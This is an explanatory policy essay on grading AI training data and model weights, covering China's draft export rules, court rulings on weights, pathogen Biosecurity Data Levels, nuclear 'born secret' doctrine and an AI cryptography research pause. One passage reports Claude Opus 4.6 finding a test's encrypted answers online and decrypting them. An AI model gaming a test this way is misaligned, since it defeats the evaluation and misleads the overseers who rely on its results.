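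The data entries need such instructions more than the rest, because a company can't determine whether a dataset is important data when some of the criteria are unpublished. The ministry promotes the draft as precise because most entries have technical thresholds, which a company can check by, for example, counting its model's parameters. The quoted wording also leaves unclear which date matters. If regulators designate a dataset as important a year after a developer trained on it, the developer may then need a licence for a model it could previously license to others without one.

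### Who would keep graded data out

The draft doesn't forbid training on core or important data, but it makes the resulting model less valuable because the developer can't sell or share it as freely. A developer that wants foreign customers therefore has a reason to leave the data out.

The strength of that reason depends on the data's grade and the company's business. It is strong for core data, because a company like Moonshot, which publishes its weights, would lose the right to do so if even a little core data entered the corpus. Important data makes little difference for the largest general-purpose models. Kimi K3 is over the parameter threshold and would need a licence anyway, so training it on important data would not change its legal category. Officials might examine the licence application more sceptically, but the company could still sell interface access without applying.

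The rule on important data therefore matters mainly for models below the thresholds, which include the specialist models for which graded records are most useful. Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants to sell hospitals in Indonesia a model that reads chest X-rays, and the hospitals insist on running it on their own machines. A version trained on 20,000 patients' X-rays might not need a licence, but a better version trained on two million probably would. The company could train both, keep the better one for China and export the other. It could also offer the better one in Indonesia through an interface, if the hospitals agreed to send their patients' scans to China, which their government may not allow.

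Carmakers can export models more easily when they are installed in cars, even though the video used to train them usually counts as important data. The ministry exempts lightweight models on users' devices and products made with the listed technologies, so a Chinese carmaker can probably ship cars to Germany with the software installed. These exemptions would not cover sending the full weights to a German supplier.

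The draft would also narrow a gap in the rules on keeping data in China. A foreign carmaker that trained a model in Shanghai on its Chinese video would need a licence to send the weights out of the country, if the model counts as a large model that provides services. Tesla, for example, could no longer assume that it was free to send weights trained in Lingang to Texas.

Developers that sell only in China have no such reason to be careful. A state-owned grid company could train on core data about the electricity network and lose nothing, since it never meant to export the model. The strength of the limit depends on how much a company needs the foreign market.

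### Three grounds for grading a model

A state can justify applying the grade of training data to a model's weights on one of three grounds. The weights may *contain* the data, so that a user can extract the records. They may *derive* from the data, because the developer used it to make them, regardless of how much the weights retain. Or they may *enable* the same uses as the data, such as working out which bridges can carry tanks, whether or not the model was trained on the records.

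The Chinese draft relies on derivation, so all that matters is whether the developer trained on the data. In principle, one can determine this from a record of the training run without studying the weights. The rule is presumably meant to stop the model from revealing the data (containment) or giving foreigners the benefits of it (enabling). Derivation, containment and enabling often go together, but in some awkward cases they don't.

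### What courts and regulators have decided

In copyright disputes, courts have considered whether a model's weights contain its training data, and privacy regulators have asked the same about personal data. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, against OpenAI. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics of well-known German songs almost word for word. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular training data and only reflect what they have learned from all of it. The court held that the memorised lyrics were reproduced in the model itself, even though they existed only as numerical parameters.

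A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided a case between the photo agency Getty Images and Stability AI, whose image generator was trained on Getty's pictures. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying, whether or not the weights stored its photographs. The judge rejected this and held that a model which has never stored or reproduced a work is not a copy of it.

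The two courts reached different outcomes on different evidence, but both asked whether the work was in the weights. The London case is more useful here because Getty's argument was close to derivation, and it failed. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office similarly made the status of weights depend on whether the model had memorised substantial protected expression.

Privacy regulators have disagreed more. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that large language models hold no personal data, because they store only word fragments and the mathematical relations between them. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, declined to go that far. It called for case-by-case assessment, with a model counting as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it is insignificant. The board added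 that if a model is anonymous, unlawful training does not by itself make its later use unlawful, which also counts against derivation.

The best precedent for grading a model by its training data comes from American consumer protection. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled its users, delete the face-recognition models it had developed with their pictures. The commission did not have to show that anyone could recover a picture from the weights. It wanted to stop the company from profiting from data it should not have used, and for that purpose it makes sense to ask whether a model was derived from the data.

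None of these decisions binds China, and a data grade protects a different interest from copyright. But they suggest that the draft goes further than it would need to if the only concern were models that contain restricted data. Weights that reproduce a restricted soil survey on request arguably count as data under the Data Security Law, so the existing rules on exporting important data could already apply to them. The draft adds control over models that don't reproduce any of the restricted data they were trained on.

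### Ten million tokens among 20 trillion

If a model takes on the grade of its training data, a general-purpose model trained on 20 trillion tokens would need an export licence even if only 10 million of those tokens were important data. That is roughly the length of 80 novels, or 0.00005% of the corpus. The licence requirement would be the same if the whole corpus were important data.

The answer under containment is less drastic, because an official who tried to extract a passage would most likely fail unless the developer had repeated the records during fine-tuning.

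For the enabling ground, the subject of the data matters more than its share of the training set. Ten million tokens of soil readings would hardly change what such a model can do, but the same amount of detailed text on the safety systems of one nuclear power station might teach it something it could learn nowhere else. Similarly, a tiny share of the data mattered in the protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues.

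Requiring a minimum share of graded data would be a poor fix, because any percentage high enough to be practical would exempt the power station case. American export law uses a similar threshold for goods. A foreign product generally escapes control if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for some destinations. A better test is whether the part of the dataset that entered the corpus would earn the grade by itself. If the 10 million tokens were clinical notes averaging 2,000 tokens per patient, they would cover 5,000 people, far below the 100,000 at which medical records become important data in Beijing's free trade zone. The notes would then not count as important data, even if the hospital's whole archive did.

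The lack of a minimum is easier to defend for important data than for core data. The licence requirement for important-data models lets officials examine a model and approve it if it neither contains nor enables anything of concern. The ban on core-data models allows no such review, so on a literal reading, one leaked document would make a model unexportable. To undo that, the developer would have to retrain from a copy saved before the document entered training, which could be very expensive if the document came early.

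### A student of the first model

Suppose a second developer trains a student model on a million answers from the first developer's model, without ever handling the original records. On a literal reading of the draft, the student has not trained on important data, so it needs no licence on that ground.

A company could therefore avoid the ban on core data by training a teacher model on that data, keeping the teacher in China, and exporting a student model that had learned the teacher's most useful skills. Regulators could argue that the teacher's answers are core data if they repeat or summarise the records. But the answers can also improve the student's judgement without restating any record, and then it is much harder to say what the student has received.

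Extending derivation to student models would close the gap but create a worse problem. People post chatbot answers all over the web, and later developers collect them. If every student inherited its teacher's grade, a few years of ordinary web crawling could spread that grade to nearly every model. Nobody could trace the inheritance, because a developer that scrapes a forum doesn't know which model wrote the posts. A workable rule would need a limit, perhaps covering only students that a company deliberately trains on a graded model's answers.

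Containment and enabling are more sensible approaches to student models, since both depend on the student itself. If the million answers used to train it were about poetry, the student probably contains nothing that warrants a grade. If they were estimates of regional freight traffic, it may be nearly as good as its teacher at making such estimates.

The exemption for interface access also has a weakness. A foreign company can pay to use a restricted Chinese model, save the answers and train its own "student" model on them. The Chinese developer can forbid this in its terms of service and watch for suspicious use, but the export controls wouldn't apply because the weights never moved. Since the student may need few examples, the developer may not notice in time.

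### A small add-on trained on core data

Developers often adapt a large model without changing its original weights. In one popular method, low-rank adaptation, they freeze the weights and train a small set of extra numbers that adjust the model's calculations. For a block of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, about 67 million numbers, a developer might add two narrow blocks, one of 8,192 by 16 and one of 16 by 8,192. Multiplied together, the narrow blocks produce a correction for every weight in the large block, but they contain only 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

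Suppose a Chinese company takes an open model that anyone can download and trains an add-on of this kind on core data about the electricity grid. In principle, derivation gives a clear result. The add-on takes the grade, and so does the combined model, but the original model doesn't. The draft's wording fits less well, because an add-on isn't a large model and can't provide a service by itself. If officials read the entry literally, the company could send the add-on abroad as a small file, and the recipient could attach it to a copy of the open model already there. Officials would presumably reject this, so the final text should mention add-ons.

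Containment may also apply. An add-on is small, but it may well have memorised some of its training records, because the company may have trained it on the same few thousand many times. Enabling is the hardest ground to apply to the file alone, because the add-on does nothing without the open model and usually produces nonsense with a different one. An official would have to test the add-on and the open model together.

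In 2024, courts in Hangzhou, China, held an AI platform liable for contributing to copyright infringement after users trained and shared add-ons for generating images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The dispute was about what people could generate and share with the add-ons, which is closer to enabling than to derivation.

Add-ons could make the draft fairly cheap to comply with. A developer can train its general-purpose model without graded data, train an add-on for its customers in China on the graded records, and export only the general-purpose model. It has to choose this approach before training, though, because once graded records have gone into the main corpus, what the model learned from them is not in a separate file that the developer can leave out of the export.

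## Grading hazardous biological data

A state could also grade data by what an AI model would learn to do with it. The clearest proposal of this kind concerns viruses. In a *Science* article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) asked governments and research funders to restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data that people could misuse with the help of AI. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), describes the proposal's five grades, called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), in more detail.

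More than 100 researchers endorsed a general appeal, issued after a conference at Asilomar in 2025, to keep AI from being used for harm such as bioweapons development. The appeal called for controls on access to data but did not contain this framework's levels. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* overstated the framework's support by reporting that these researchers had endorsed it. Four of the twelve people who wrote the Science article had joined the appeal.

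### Levels 0 to 4

The level of a dataset depends on what an AI system could reasonably be expected to learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | What a user would need |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing listed below | Nothing, though the holder may monitor use |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, with logged and rate-limited downloads |
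| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | An accredited identity and a hardware key |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or evade immunity and treatment | Approval for the particular use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes a variant of a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its known natural forms | Screening in advance and closer monitoring |

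Each level keeps the controls of the levels below it, so someone who uses BDL-3 data also needs the hardware key and has their downloads logged. From BDL-2 upwards, the holder would hide identifiers in the data to help trace a leaked copy, although Bloomfield and colleagues admit that such marks don't yet survive editing reliably. The names imitate laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems don't correspond, so BDL-3 data need not come from a level 3 laboratory.

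In a secure research environment, researchers send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. British health researchers already use one, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records. Training a large model inside such an environment would be new and would need far more computing power than these platforms usually have. The environment would also have to stop researchers from taking out the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

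These controls apply to training much more directly than China's duties for important data do, because a researcher with access to BDL-3 data would need approval for each training project.

### Who would assign a level

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write the classification rules, which would work roughly as follows:

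1. The scientist in charge of a project proposes a level before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool from the Board.
2. A committee at the scientist's institution, or one for the region, reviews the proposal within a guaranteed time.
3. The Board itself reviews the more worrying types of experiment.
4. A scientist or committee that disagrees with a decision can appeal to an independent body.

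The proposal includes a deadline and an appeal because of problems at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees control access to human genetic data. Scientists have waited months for decisions, found some of them arbitrary, and had little or no way to challenge them. The proposal gives the job to a separate board because the NIH also funds much of the research it oversees. However, the NIH could write a first version of the rules if Congress is slow.

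The levels would cover only new data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, the senior author of the Science article, said in *Bioinfohazards*, a March 2026 Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, that removing existing data from the internet would be impossible and probably not worth the effort. Early classification also avoids a problem that arose with two 2012 papers on making a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. The journals alerted the US government before publication, but by then the experiments were finished.

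### The premises of the argument

The case for the levels needs all of these to be true:

1. What a biological model can do depends on the data it learned from.
2. Only a small part of biological data gives a model dangerous abilities.
3. Scientists can identify that part in advance.
4. It is not yet public.
5. The people who hold it will follow the rules.

The experiments on models trained without viral data support the first premise. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, describes its performance on the viral tasks as effectively random. But those experiments withheld sequences, so they mostly tested BDL-1 data. The strictest controls would apply to functional data, which links a virus's genetic sequence to traits such as how well it evades antibodies. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs such data because a sequence alone reveals too little about how a virus behaves in a living body.

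Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone. *The time window before biological AI spreads* likewise describes models that gain "biological fluency" directly from huge collections of sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the levels would need revision if larger models can infer function this way. They ask for experiments that withhold one type of data at a time, which would be the best way to settle the question.

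Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0 and that the top two levels would affect a few dozen laboratories at most, but she says nobody has the figures to check this. The percentage may also understate the burden on researchers, because the petabytes of raw sequences in public archives count toward the total, while most of what a vaccine researcher needs could be at BDL-3.

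BDL-1 is also broad. Plants are eukaryotes, so a botanist who sequences a new tomato virus would apparently have to put the results under managed access, even though the virus can't infect people. This is a small burden for one botanist, but it could complicate the automatic collection of sequences from hundreds of laboratories.

Identifying the data in advance is harder than the table suggests. Each criterion depends on what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American research policy for asking scientists to apply this same phrase, because it leads to subjective and inconsistent decisions. They respond that the criteria are a first draft, which the Board would turn into technical rules listing virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data.

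Such lists would be easier to apply but would lose some of the advantage of grading by capability. A list of virus families is close to a list of known pathogens and might omit an unfamiliar virus. A laboratory also can't use a list to predict its results. Data belongs at BDL-4 if it concerns a variant more dangerous than the natural forms, and the laboratory may discover that only after the experiment. The rules would therefore need a way to raise the data's level after the experiment, before the laboratory shares it.

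Much of the relevant sequence data is already public, so the proposal's value depends on how much more dangerous the data of the next few years will be. Pannu expects large investments in functional data now that AI has made it more valuable. She thinks this data is a useful point of control because it is expensive to produce, requiring a laboratory and expertise. Controls on new datasets could prevent a lot of harm if she is right that models need functional data, but they would come too late if sequences turn out to be enough. Control may also become harder as robots make experiments cheaper.

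The United States usually attaches safety rules to federal grants, which makes it doubtful that all data holders would comply, since a company that takes no grants can ignore the rules. Pannu says the government knows little about what private laboratories are doing. The proposal would bind everyone by law, but a regulator would still have to find any laboratory that didn't declare its data. Drug companies at least have a commercial reason to keep their data private.

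Academics, by contrast, have an incentive to release their work openly. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, written by a member of university promotion committees, points out that these committees have only recently started to reward open software and probably won't give similar credit for managed-access releases. Secure environments are also expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a platform that small laboratories can use.

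Even a well-enforced American law would not bind a laboratory in another country that posts similar data. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) noted that most of the high-level data comes from the United States, which would give an American law considerable reach at first. Pannu is also hopeful about China. She argues that a pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a state, because the state can't aim it and would have to vaccinate its own population secretly. She is more worried about small groups and lone actors, and thinks even minor barriers would hinder them.

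AI agents may make minor barriers less effective. Nathan Labenz, the host of Cognitive Revolution, mentions a case reported by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.6 was stuck on a test question, found the test's encrypted answers online and worked out how to decrypt them. A login or download limit might be little more effective against a determined user with such an agent. The approval and isolation required at BDL-3 should be harder to get around.

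### Dangerous to leak or dangerous to learn from

Suppose hospitals in Beijing pool the treatment records of 150,000 flu patients. The city's export rules classify medical records on that many people as important data because a leak could affect public interests. A model trained on them might learn who recovers quickly and how long patients stay in hospital, but almost nothing about how to alter a virus, so the records would be BDL-0.

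The hospitals then add a table of a few hundred rows that links variants of the virus to how easily each one spread. The table barely changes the harm an official would expect from a leak of patient records, and the collection is still important data. But its Biosecurity Data Level rises from 0 to 3, because a model could learn from the table what helps the virus spread. If a scientist copied only the table, the copy would still be BDL-3, but its Chinese grade could well fall to general. A Chinese official could keep it at important, since the national standard also considers illegal use and public interests, but would have to recognise the danger without a large number of patients to draw attention to it.

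Once the table is on the open web, a leak can do no further harm, so a grade based on leaks loses most of its purpose. A model can still learn from the table, so a grade based on training still matters. The proposal exempts old public data because nobody can withdraw it, but that data may still be harmful.

A capability-based grade is also easier for countries to share, because a dataset that could help someone start a pandemic threatens every country in much the same way. China's grades protect Chinese interests, so another state has no reason to adopt China's list of sensitive harbours.

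Pannu says that models trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data should also be shared only securely, because publishing them would undo the protection of the data. The data is graded by what it enables, and the model inherits restrictions from its training data. This resembles China's draft export rule, although the data's grade in Pannu's proposal is much more closely related to what the model might do. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) instead suggests reviewing a model's risks and benefits if it was trained on sensitive biological data or is reasonably expected to have a dangerous capability.

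### Whether controls would have slowed the COVID-19 response

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have applied if they had been in force at the start of 2020. Researchers openly shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such results to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The genome would probably have been BDL-1, but much of the laboratory work would have been BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

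The Science article anticipates this problem and recommends expert panels that could lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread. A panel would have had to recognise the emergency before most governments did, and it might not have met yet. The commentary broadly supports the proposal but concludes that the exception must work without long deliberation.

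In Pannu's account, designing the vaccine on a computer was very fast, while clinical trials, approval and distribution took much longer. This suggests that a short delay would have done limited harm. But trials can't start until there is something to test, so losing two weeks at the design stage could still have delayed the vaccine by two weeks.

Her account also shows a gap in the exception. Vaccine designers knew which viral protein to target because of years of research on the related virus that caused the earlier SARS outbreak. The companion paper would lift restrictions on data about pathogens "causing a significant and ongoing disease outbreak", which in 2020 would have covered the new virus but, read literally, not the older one. Vaccine researchers who already had approval could have used the older data, but a team that switched to the new virus in January might have had to apply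 first.

A better exception could take effect automatically. For example, data on a newly discovered human virus, and possibly on related viruses, could stay open for the first few months unless the Board decided otherwise. This would sometimes expose dangerous data, because the measurements that most help vaccine designers are often those that could help someone make the virus more harmful.

### Open science and the Genesis Mission

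Open data has served biology very well, and Bloomfield and colleagues want to preserve it in almost every field. It lets researchers check each other's work, combine datasets and find uses the original laboratory never considered. An approval system is particularly bad for these unforeseen uses, because applicants must state a purpose in advance. The loss is also hard to measure, since nobody records the discoveries researchers would have made with data they never saw.

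The proposal could help open science in one respect. If the data needed to give a model dangerous skills is hard to obtain, developers can publish models trained without it and worry less that someone will add those skills later. Bloomfield and colleagues present this as a way to protect open-source biology, where academics routinely build on one another's models.

The US government, meanwhile, is trying to bring much more scientific data together for AI. In late 2025, the White House announced the Genesis Mission to build AI systems trained on huge scientific datasets. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, reported that several federal agencies were contributing. The biomedical part began in October 2026. According to *NIH Launches Bio Genesis Mission to Build SI-Ready Data* (2026), the NIH will work with the Department of Energy, the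 research organisation Biohub and other partners to combine existing datasets and prepare them for models that predict how any cell responds to disease or treatment.

This conflicts with the levels less than it first appears to. Pannu counts models of cells among the clearly beneficial projects that governments should speed up, and most of the data for these models would be BDL-0. But training them requires measurements from many more cell types and conditions than scientists have studied. If those conditions include infection with human viruses, some of the results could be BDL-3, and an agency with orders to make data widely available might not want to withhold them.

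Central collection could make controls easier, because one repository can check users more consistently than hundreds of laboratory websites. In a memo on the Genesis Mission, Judd (2026) recommends broad access with proportionate controls on sensitive data, and warns that without coordination the new efforts could be as fragmented as the old ones. The memo builds on *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, in which a congressional commission on biotechnology (NSCEB) proposed a single entry point to high-quality biological data. Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND, interviewed in Owens's *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), similarly supported large "biodata factories" as long as the most easily misused datasets went only to legitimate scientists.

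### Adoption in 2026

As of early December 2026, no government or major funder appears to have adopted the levels. The closest example is a plan by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. CEPI plans to tier access to its Pandemic Preparedness Engine by how easily people could misuse the data or AI tools, with stricter checks on users at higher tiers. Unlike the levels, this plan covers only one organisation's platform and includes tools as well as data. CEPI is also introducing its first general biosecurity policy for the projects it funds, starting with new awards, as described in its *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity, requires its researchers to consider how others might misuse their data, but its *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* doesn't sort data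 into levels.

In the United States, support for the idea has come mainly from outside government. RAND's August 2026 report recommended protecting sensitive biological datasets as part of a layered defence. The same week, *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report led by Sherwood Randall, called for a federal office for biological data and wider access controls based on sensitivity.

The government has so far acted on experiments, through a policy issued on 20 July that defines the riskiest life-science research and bars federal funding for it (United States Government, 2026). If the policy covers the experiments that would produce BDL-4 data, federally funded scientists will have less of that data to classify. But a funding ban alone can't stop a private laboratory that takes no federal money from doing the experiments and posting the results.

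## Knowledge that is secret whoever produces it

Biosecurity Data Levels would apply to new datasets, so they wouldn't cover a dangerous idea that someone works out from published papers. American law has covered such ideas since 1946, but only in the nuclear field. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept. The 1954 definition covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

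The definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who produced the data. Lawyers call it "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it, without any official's decision. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* contrasts this with ordinary classified information, which the government must own, produce or control, and which is not secret until an official classifies it. Restricted Data can come from a private laboratory or a student's notebook. It is a crime to communicate it with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that others will use it to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

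*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history from the early 2000s, calls the two acts the only American statutes to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 comes close, since it lets officials keep private inventions secret. But they must issue an order for each invention, and they normally learn of an invention only when the inventor applies for a patent.

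Information becomes Restricted Data automatically, but it has been hard to return to that category once officials remove it. They have moved some of it to Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name, so that the armed forces and intelligence agencies could use it more easily. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*, this included some sensitive design information. In 2011 the energy secretary, Steven Chu, asked Congress to amend the law because his department had no power to reverse such a move.

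### The hydrogen bomb article

The government tested the doctrine against a private author in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and worked out how a hydrogen bomb works. He described it in an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, partly to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons. The editors sent the department a draft to check for accuracy, and the government sued to stop publication.

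The government's lawyers accepted that much of the science was public, but they argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". This is classification by compilation again, but here the government applied it to a private citizen's work.

In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and many skilled people, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war, while wrongly ruling for the government would curtail the freedom to publish. He also set a low bar for the editors' state of mind. As Zhang and Henderson read the decision, once he had found the information potentially harmful,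 he more or less assumed that the editors had reason to believe it was.

The magazine appealed, but the case ended before the appeals court ruled. Other people had started to reconstruct the secret themselves. One of them, a programmer named Charles Hansen, set out his version in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison published the letter in September 1979. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article that November.

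No appeals court has since decided whether Congress can make a private person's own inference secret without violating the First Amendment. Warren issued only a preliminary injunction, without a full trial, and his decision doesn't bind other courts. The case also showed a practical weakness in the doctrine, because by suing, the government revealed that Morland had got something important right. His article is now easy to find online, and a large web crawl may well include it.

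### Outputs and weights as Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson argue that the doctrine could apply to AI models. If a model gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb, the answer is data on weapon design, even if the model assembled it from public sources, and giving it to the user is a form of communication. AI companies have warned publicly that their models might come to pose nuclear risks, and a court as strict as Warren's could take those warnings as evidence that the developer had reason to believe the answer might do harm. Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" of liability.

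They extend the argument to weights. If the public can retrieve nuclear information from the weights, then the weights, or the part of them responsible for that information, may be Restricted Data as soon as training puts the information there. If the developer keeps the weights and can filter the model's outputs to users, perhaps only the outputs are Restricted Data. Publishing the weights would therefore be much riskier than offering the model through an interface.

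The distinction makes practical sense, but it fits poorly with a rule under which information is secret from its creation. A filter restricts who can get the information out of the weights without removing it from them. If the doctrine applies to weights at all, it should arguably apply to a developer's private copy too, and engineers without a security clearance would then be working with Restricted Data every day. Separating the restricted information from the rest of the weights isn't realistic either, for the same reason that nobody can mark the part of a network that holds one battlefield report.

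The argument about the developer's state of mind also seems weaker than the one about outputs. *The Progressive*'s editors had read the article they wanted to publish, whereas a developer hasn't read the millions of answers its model gives each day. A general warning that models could become dangerous is weak evidence that the developer had reason to expect harm from a particular answer.

A model can produce a bomb design that sounds confident but would never work. Read literally, "all data" on weapon design includes it. If the law covers only correct designs, the developer needs someone with a clearance to identify them, which would reveal the secret. For this reason, Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and guidance. They note that private conversations with officials may work for a few large laboratories but not for the smaller developers that will reach the same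 capabilities later.

Suppose a developer leaves an AI agent running overnight on a problem in fusion physics, and the agent works out part of a weapon design without being asked to. On a strict reading, the log became Restricted Data as soon as the agent wrote it, before anyone had read it, and the engineer who opens it in the morning has no clearance. A prosecution is hard to imagine, because nobody meant any harm or had reason to expect the result. But the company might have to lock the log away, which would keep its own safety staff from studying what went wrong.

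Zhang and Henderson end by suggesting that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps put less effort into restricting information and more into the later steps between having that knowledge and acting on it.

### What nuclear secrecy depends on

The case for treating other hazardous knowledge the same way depends on how much it resembles bomb design. Classifying knowledge from the moment it is created seems to work only when the field is narrow enough that secrecy doesn't hinder other research, and when few people are capable of working in it. It also helps if a physical bottleneck stops most people who learn the secret from using it.

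Bomb design is a fairly narrow field, but the 1946 Act put nuclear power under the same controls. Congress had to loosen them in 1954 so that private companies could build reactors.

Non-experts entered the field quite early. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate and by his own account a below-average physics student, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. The government classified his work. Morland, who had no physics degree, followed three years later.

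The bottleneck is the material, as Phillips meant to show. He argued that the government should guard plutonium more carefully because almost any intelligent person could manage the design. Warren's remark about the industrial base is similar. The secrecy of bomb designs has therefore never had to be perfect. It can slow down a country that has the factories, while the difficulty of getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium stops nearly everyone else. For a hazard with no such bottleneck, secrecy would be the only barrier, and a single leak could undo it.

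Virology is less suited to a born-secret rule on all counts. Vaccine designers need to know what makes a virus spread, thousands of laboratories work with viruses, and the obstacles to misuse are skill and equipment rather than a rare material that governments can lock up. A born-secret rule might have made it illegal to share early findings on how the COVID-19 virus attaches to human cells until an official declassified them. Biologists have tended to prefer milder measures. In 2002, for example, the American Society for Microbiology began screening papers submitted to its journals for information that others could misuse.

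### Cryptography and the Bernstein case

Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information with codes, was once more like bomb design in that most of its experts worked for governments. That was the case until the 1970s. When university researchers began publishing important results, American officials tried various ways to restrain them.

In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the American government, warned a professional society that discussing cryptography at an international meeting might violate arms-export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own, and the researchers presented their papers anyway. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, had tried to patent. It withdrew the order within months, after protests. In 1981 a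 committee of academics and officials settled on voluntary review, in which researchers could choose to send papers to the agency before publication and were free to ignore its advice. Congress never passed an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography.

The government's main remaining tool was export law, which in the early 1990s treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. Snuffle was awkward to control because it turned a hash function into a cipher with a small amount of extra code, and the rules didn't restrict hash functions.

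Bernstein sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on publishing it. A panel of the appeals court agreed by two votes to one in 1999. The full court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. A judge dismissed the rest of the lawsuit in 2003. Like the *Progressive* case, it ended without a binding appeals-court ruling because the government gave way.

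Bernstein wanted to publish a way of protecting messages, while the 2026 dispute is about ways of breaking that protection. The government's interest is easier to understand in the 2026 case, but code-breaking lacks most of what makes nuclear secrecy workable.

| | Nuclear weapon design | Making viruses more dangerous | Breaking encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow field | Mostly, apart from nuclear power | No, overlaps with vaccine research | No, overlaps with number theory and computer science |
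| Few capable people | Less true since the 1970s | No, thousands of laboratories | Less and less, since AI models now find attacks |
| Physical bottleneck | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Skill and equipment | Computing power, for some attacks |
| Remedy once the secret is out | Nothing comparable | Vaccines, after a delay | Different encryption, over several years |

The most important difference is in the last row. Engineers who learn that a code is weak can replace it, but publishing how a bomb works doesn't help anyone defend against it.

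### The pause in cryptography research

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

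It handled later discoveries differently. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as citing recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography "currently in use". The next day the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused cryptography research at the agency's request.

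The two companies responded on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026) among others. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement doesn't mention a pause.

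There is good but not conclusive evidence that a pause took place. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google had also paused. Google's work had been stopped since November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reports that the agency pushed back on these accounts on 8 December, describing its work with the companies as protection against foreign spies and denying that it wanted to slow technological progress. That denial could be true even if the agency had asked for a halt to one line of research.

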